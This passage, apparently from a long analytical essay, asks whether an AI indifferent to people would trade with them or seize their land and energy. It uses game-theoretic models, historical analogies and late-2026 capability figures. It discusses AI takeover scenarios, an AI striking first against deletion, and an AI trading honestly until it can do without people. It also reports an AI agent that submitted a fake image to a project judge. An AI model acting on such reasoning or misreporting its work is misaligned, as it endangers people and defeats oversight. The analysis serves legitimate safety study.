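The proofs are simple and may seem trivial to readers who already agree with the conclusion. They assume an agent that can work out the best plan and has fixed preferences about the whole world, and they treat other powerful agents as predictable features of a region. The theorems therefore show what a very capable, indifferent agent would do, but they aren't evidence that real AIs will be indifferent. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, criticizes both this attempt to prove that AI would seek power and later ones. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least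 some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may not help much in predicting what AIs will do.

A small *d* might be enough if the AI had little to gain. In a reply to Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he points out that people would spend far more than that on many goals, including helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. Even a faint preference for keeping people alive could therefore outweigh the gain.

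Yudkowsky's figures make the sacrifice look even smaller. He estimates that all human bodies together run on 800 gigawatts, about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be a small fraction of a cent, though this leaves out the energy needed to grow food.

Soares replies in his post that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it human values in full. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent. The two disagree about what an AI would care about, but neither expects people's usefulness as workers to determine whether it spares them.

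### What a fight would cost

Fighting uses up resources, destroys some of what the winner wanted, and may end in defeat. Salib and Goldstein's law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) gives the example of a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side would end up with 40 per cent on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 per cent.

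By the same reasoning, a weaker humanity would get much less. If the AI would win 99 times out of 100 and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, the AI can expect about 98 per cent from fighting. Both sides would still be better off with a deal, but people could keep at most 2 per cent. If AI had made the world very rich, everyone might live well on that. But people would have it only because they could do damage, and they would lose it if the AI found a way to win without risk.

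Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to gain more by taking than by trading. It would need cheap weapons that left the world's resources intact, and it would have to act before people could destroy those resources, as retreating armies have burned their crops.

Costs like these help explain why countries mostly trade with weaker neighbours rather than invade them. Armstrong notes that much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild. War would also damage the invading country, and its leaders would have to persuade their own public to support it. An AI that could replace workers and rebuild quickly would have fewer of these reasons to hold back.

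If there are many AIs with different goals, they may also want secure property among themselves. An AI that robbed its human suppliers might find other AIs unwilling to lend to it or leave goods in its care. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent to those merchants couldn't get their money back and became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general.

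Rivalry between AIs could also make things worse for people. Christiano thinks the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover is a conflict between powerful AIs. Seizing people's resources might put one AI only a few days ahead. That lead would hardly matter to AIs as a whole, but it could win that AI a much larger share of everything. Even AIs that respected one another's property might agree not to respect people's property.

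### Trade and dispossession in North America

Settlers in North America made an exception of that kind. Europeans and Native Americans traded furs and deerskins on a large scale, contrary to what some writers on AI say, and Massachusetts for a time accepted wampum (shell beads) as legal money. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2021) describes trading networks that had carried Indigenous surpluses across the continent.

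The early United States also acquired land by agreement, recognizing Indigenous nations as sovereign and signing treaties with them. Carlos and colleagues place these transfers on a spectrum from free, mutually beneficial exchange to outright theft, so a signed treaty doesn't prove the deal was fair.

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) models the choice between bargaining and fighting over land. According to The American Conservative, the choice depended on how much each side stood to lose by fighting compared with bargaining. Better weapons reduced what a side stood to lose by fighting, while a tribe's clear land rights, if other tribes recognized them, made bargaining easier. The International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the paper reports that treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, after which war became the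 usual way to settle disputes.

It also mattered who did the fighting and who paid for it. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes an account of the same research that points to the standing army established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who took Indigenous land by force usually had to fight for it themselves, alone or with local militias, which gave them more reason to negotiate. Afterwards, they could get the land while soldiers took most of the risk and taxpayers paid most of the expense.

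This history supports Yudkowsky on the main point, since profitable trade did not protect Indigenous people's land. They could sell furs only while they had somewhere to hunt, and many settlers wanted the hunting grounds more than the furs. The history is also a reason not to rely on AIs' need for secure property to protect humans, because a society can depend on trade and the rule of law and still deny one group their protection. Carlos and colleagues show that American courts, Congress, presidents and the army strengthened settlers' property rights while increasingly disregarding Indigenous ones.

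### Giving AIs the right to trade

Salib and Goldstein argue that changing the law could make trade the better choice for both sides. An AI is now the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the law would help. An AI that expected this would have reason to strike first, and people would have reason to fear that it might. They represent the situation with these payoffs:

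| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each get 1,000 when they could each have had 3,000. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They can't solve this by signing a contract not to attack, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it.

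A legal right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably help either, because whatever the AI gains from it comes out of the humans' share. Suppose a one-sided attack gives humans 3,999 instead of 5,000. They would have to give up 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile for the AI. They would then have 2,999, less than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AI alone.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People and AIs could then make many small deals that courts can enforce. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than 5,000, which is more than it would gain from a successful surprise attack.

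That result depends on how much the winner of an attack can earn from what it seizes. If seized resources worth 5,000 earned 0.06 per cent in the time it takes to complete one deal, they would yield 3 in that time, the same as the deal. With one deal a day, trade would match seizure only if the seized resources earned less than about 24 per cent a year. With one deal a year, they would have to earn less than 0.06 per cent a year.

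Salib and Goldstein ignore that people, and perhaps AIs, value later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including this would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But if each deal is worth over 0.06 per cent less than the one before, the total value will never reach 5,000, however many deals there are.

In another respect, the model makes trade look worse than it should, because it leaves out the 3,000 that each side can get from its own resources if neither attacks. With that included, trade needs to make up only the remaining 2,000, which takes 667 deals, and the critical rate rises to 0.15 per cent.

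The assumption that the AI gains 3 from every deal is more doubtful, because at competitive prices it might gain almost nothing. Salib and Goldstein also expect that a more powerful AI will generally gain more from bargaining with people, because its own time becomes more valuable. In the inspector's case, this would be true only if the AI improved mainly at tasks other than hers. If it improved equally at everything, it would gain more by taking her land but no more by trading with her.

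They accept that their proposal works in the long run only if human labour stays valuable to AIs. Trading existing resources can postpone a conflict, but only until those resources belong to whoever values them most. As an example of how labour could stay valuable, they imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is short of computer chips. It would rather pay people to maintain its servers than use computing time on the job, and people don't need chips to live. They concede that an AI short of energy instead would have reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Even the AI that is short of chips would have something to gain by force, because people currently own the data centers.

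Salib and Goldstein cite a review as evidence that trade promotes peace. It found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. All of this evidence is about dealings between people, none of whom could cheaply replace everyone on the other side.

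The case for giving AIs legal rights is stronger where trade is already the better choice. Even then, a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well, so mutual fear could still start a war that neither side wants. People could give AIs a reason to expect peace by publicly committing to honour AIs' contracts and property, and a long record of kept agreements would build trust on both sides.

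Rights could also help AIs buy weapons or computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore recognize an AI's contracts and property only as long as it didn't use its wealth to become more dangerous, and they advise against any right for AIs to copy or improve themselves. They concede that granting an AI rights would make no difference if it could already defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had no use for human work.

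## Estimating how long cooperation would last

An AI with no concern for people would trade with them only while trade paid better than taking what they have. The inspector's figures, counted in AI-hours a day, put the earlier tests into one condition. The AI keeps trading with her while

*v* − *t* + *F* > *s*

Here *v* is the value of her work (the hours she works times the replication cost of each hour), *t* is the transaction cost of dealing with her, and *s* is the value of the land and energy she uses. *F* is the loss the AI expects from a conflict, divided by the number of days it would hold what it took. At the start, *v* is 0.8, *t* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.2, but *F* is unknown.

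This version of the test favors trade because it assumes that she lives off her own land and that the AI keeps the full value of her work. Paying her a wage would make trade less attractive to the AI. If the AI could use force at no loss to itself, it would gain even more by making her work unpaid, and the condition would then show only how long the AI had a reason to keep her alive.

| | As AI improves | What nobody knows yet |
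|---|---|---|
| Value of her work, *v* | Falls, unless AI improves only at other tasks | How fast, and whether some tasks stay out of AI's reach |
| Transaction cost, *t* | Falls if AI supervises faster, but not if it has to watch her live | How much of the supervision people could do themselves |
| Cost of conflict, *F* | Falls as the AI becomes surer of winning, rises as it has more to lose | Its size, and which effect is stronger |
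| Value of her land and energy, *s* | Rises as AI needs less energy, falls as farming needs less land | Whether land or energy will run short |

The AI's expected loss from conflict is the hardest quantity to estimate. If the AI would lose everything it owns by failing, its expected loss is its wealth times its chance of failing. An AI that became ten times richer while its chance of failing dropped from 10 to 1 per cent would therefore be as cautious as before. The estimate also depends on how long the AI plans to hold the land. A fight that takes 730 AI-hours per person averages 0.2 AI-hours a day over ten years, but only 0.02 over a century. Armstrong's point in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* about longer futures therefore holds for losses that the AI incurs only once.

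### How soon taking would win

Suppose the AI doubles its speed at everything each year, so the replication cost halves. The inspector's day is worth 0.8 AI-hours now, 0.4 in a year and 0.2 in two years, when it only just matches her land and energy. If supervising her takes a fixed 0.1 AI-hours, her work has to be worth at least 0.3, and it drops below that after about 1.4 years. In general, as long as *F* is smaller than *s* and *t* doesn't change, trade lasts for

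*D* × log₂(*v* / (*s* + *t* − *F*))

years, where *D* is the number of years the replication cost takes to halve.

| Assumptions | Years until trade ends | What the AI does then |
|---|---|---|
| Replication cost halves yearly, no other costs | 2.0 | Takes her land |
| The same, with supervision at a fixed 0.1 | 1.4 | Takes her land |
| Supervision starts at 0.1 but halves yearly too | 1.8 | Takes her land |
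| Fixed supervision, and the AI's energy needs halve yearly | 0.8 | Takes her land |
| Fixed supervision, conflict costs 0.1 | 2.0 | Takes her land |
| Fixed supervision, conflict costs more than 0.2 | 3.0 | Leaves her alone |
| Fixed supervision, replication cost halves every five years | 7.1 | Takes her land |
| The same, and conflict costs more than 0.2 | 15.0 | Leaves her alone |

She keeps her land for as long as the AI would lose a lot in a conflict, but even then she loses her job once her work is worth less than the 0.1 AI-hours spent supervising her.

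The pace of improvement matters far more than the starting figures. If her work were worth ten times as much at the start, trade would last 3.3 years longer. If her land and energy were worth only a tenth as much, because most of the cost of AI is in chips, the 1.4 years would become 2.7. But if the replication cost halved every five years instead of every year, all these periods would be five times as long. Her pay also matters. If she held out for half the value of her work, it would take only five months for taking her land to become the better option for the AI.

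Halving every year is slow by recent standards. Epoch AI's lowest estimate is that the price of a given level of AI performance falls ninefold a year, which means it halves about every four months. That applies to work AI can already do. For work that no AI can do, the replication cost is infinite and hasn't started to fall. For many jobs, there might therefore be a wait of unknown length followed by a quick decline.

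People's usefulness might also recover after it declines. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith imagines that AI takes over medicine and that doctors become worth hiring again ten years later, when AI has more valuable uses. By then the medical schools would have withered. A temporary loss of usefulness could become permanent because nobody kept up the skills.

### When both sides can see the end coming

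These dates assume that each side waits until the balance shifts. If both sides can work out when that will happen, they have reason to act earlier.

Suppose people and an AI know that, from 2032 onwards, the AI will do better by taking than by trading. In 2031, people have no future trade to protect, so they might as well cut the power to its data centers. The AI can foresee this and would rather strike first, in 2030. People can foresee that too, so they have a reason to strike in 2029. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so no year is safe for cooperation. Game theorists call this unravelling, and it threatens any repeated deal with a known last round in which each side would gain by cheating.

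Cooperation can last if neither side knows when the last round will be. Suppose the two sides face Salib and Goldstein's choice every year (3,000 each for peace, 1,000 each for war, 5,000 for attacking alone) and no single attack is decisive. The attacker gains 2,000 now but loses 2,000 in each later year, because both sides spend those years fighting. Keeping the peace is therefore worthwhile if each side expects at least one more year on average. This holds when the chance of another round is always 50 per cent or more.

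Uncertainty about when the interaction will end sustains cooperation only while the chance of another round stays high enough. If that threshold is one half, and both sides know the chance will fall below it in 2032 and stay there, cooperation unravels from 2032 just as it would from a fixed end. Uncertainty also doesn't help if one attack can settle everything, because the attacker then has no later rounds to lose.

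Unravelling also requires both sides to know roughly when cooperation will end, and the AI may know this much better than people do. It could then trade honestly until it was ready to do without them. A long record of kept agreements is reassuring while the AI still needs people, but it is weak evidence of what the AI will do afterwards.

### Weak, strong and civilization-sized AI

Replies to Katja Grace's essay on trading with ants suggest that an AI would probably trade less with humans as it became more capable. An AI about as capable as a person would readily trade with human organizations that were useful to it. One as capable as a large organization might still trade a fair amount, because it couldn't defeat the rest of the world. An AI that matched the whole of human civilization, and was perhaps about to surround the Sun with solar collectors, might have no reason to trade at all.

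At the start of this sequence, human work is valuable and conflict with humans is dangerous for an AI. By the end, neither may be true, and what happens in between depends on which changes first. An AI might learn to defeat humanity through one specialized skill, such as hacking, before it could do most human work cheaply. It would then still need workers but have little reason to pay them. If human work lost its value first, people would lose their jobs, but it would still be hard to take their property by force.

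The speed of the sequence also matters. If it takes decades, an AI in the early part has a reputation to protect, and governments have time to notice what is happening. If it takes months, only a few AI companies may ever get to bargain. The replies also raise the possibility that an AI trained on human writing would come to like authentic human things for their own sake. That might keep people alive, but possibly more like zoo animals than trading partners.

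### What the late-2026 figures measure

The usual indicators cover human work, and they mainly measure whether AI can do a job at all, not how much compute the job takes. None of them measures what an AI would lose in a conflict or how valuable human land would be to it.

The evaluation organisation METR tracks AI models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish work that takes a person about a week. They do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found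 none of the evaluations good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close.

Using 3.6 months as the halving time in the formula would be a mistake, because an AI that can handle a task twice as long may use just as much compute for each human hour it replaces. The time horizon shows which tasks have a finite replication cost, but not how high that cost is.

The trend looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But a tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so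 going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Horizons measured on everyday work are much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. Critics object that some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible, and that Anthropic, which publishes less of this data, may be far ahead. Even so, the gap suggests that people still do a lot that benchmarks miss.

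The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring replication cost. It gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to data analysis, half of which took professionals more than 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent in July 2026. By November the record was 41.3 per cent, as Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

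The projects were worth $600 each on average, according to figures in 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), and July's best agent could spend up to $150 on each. When it succeeded, its work cost at most a quarter of the average price. But about five out of six attempts failed, so a client who spent $150 on every attempt would have paid about $930 for each acceptable result. With the same limit and November's success rate, the cost of an acceptable result falls to about $360, well below the freelancer's price.

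The client also needs someone to check which results are good. AI judges overstated one AI model's success rate nearly threefold. In a 3D modelling project, that AI had submitted a fake image, and only a judge who opened the 3D model could have noticed. Checking is therefore still useful human work. Every project in the index can be done on a computer, so the results don't measure how well AI could do the work of nurses or site inspectors.

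There is a similar gap in ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as graphic design and planning research, and the best models scored 65 per cent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

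AI's share of AI research affects how fast everything else changes. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and humans supervised the work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI complete 46 per cent of the research tasks that take people two to four hours, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in one area. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

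METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these conclusions. If progress has doubled in speed, the inspector's 1.4 years would shrink to about eight months.

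Forecasters at the AI Futures Project responded by bringing their dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. The term means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. Because this definition compares AI alone with humans alone, people could still add something to a team of such AIs, just as the inspector adds to an economy of AIs that are better at inspecting.

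Workers' share of income is the least informative indicator about AI so far. American workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). On a different official measure, the share fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

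Recent AI can't have caused most of that decline. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates its beginning to 2001. The latest drop was unusually fast, at 0.9 percentage points in one quarter, but corporate profits rose by 9 per cent in the same quarter, and a jump in profits lowers workers' share even if nobody's pay falls. Wages can keep rising while the share shrinks, as they do in several of the economic models of AI. Falling real wages in jobs AI had learned to do would be better evidence that people were becoming less useful.

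### What could buy more time

Smith favours a legal limit on data centers, though perhaps one less strict than the hard cap Senator Bernie Sanders advocates. If nobody may run AI on the inspector's land, the land is worth to an AI's owner only what it could earn from other uses, and her food stays affordable. A limit on compute might also slow AI research. If it lengthened the halving time from one year to two, the 1.4 years would become 2.8.

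However, software can become more efficient without new buildings, so her work could keep losing value even under a strict cap. The cap would also restrain an AI acting for itself only if somebody could enforce it.

Voters already favour limits on data centers, at least near their homes. On November 3, 2026, they sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. The complaint about bills is an early, small example of people competing with AI for energy. But a developer who loses a vote in one town can build in another, and the world's computing power for AI was still growing fast.

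Broad ownership of AI would give people an income once their wages fell, and it could also make it harder to take what others own by force. If one company controlled all the most capable AI, its owners might be able to overpower everyone else. If many groups each controlled some of it, an attacker would have to defeat or win over the others. Most people couldn't buy a large enough stake quickly, though. Someone who saved a tenth of her pay for two years would have about ten weeks' wages to invest. If there were only two years, governments would have to hand out shares or tax the owners while they still had the power to.

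People could also bargain now for later protection. One reply to Grace suggests giving an AI things it wants while it is weak, in exchange for a promise of about one part in a hundred million of the universe once it is strong. The AI would give up almost nothing, and even that share would be enormous by human standards.

The AI would have to keep its promise even after it had stopped needing people. By then, it would have to lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain from the resources, which in the inspector's case are worth 0.2 AI-hours a day. Other AIs might impose that loss by refusing to deal with a partner known to cheat, and the legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would give AIs contracts of their own to protect. An AI might also keep promises because its developers had built it to do so.

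In each case, people would need a way to tell whether the AI's promise was sincere. If they could examine an AI's intentions that closely, they might also be able to build one that cared about them, and then they wouldn't need the bargain. Waiting for better methods would leave people with less to bargain with if the value of their work to the AI halves each year.
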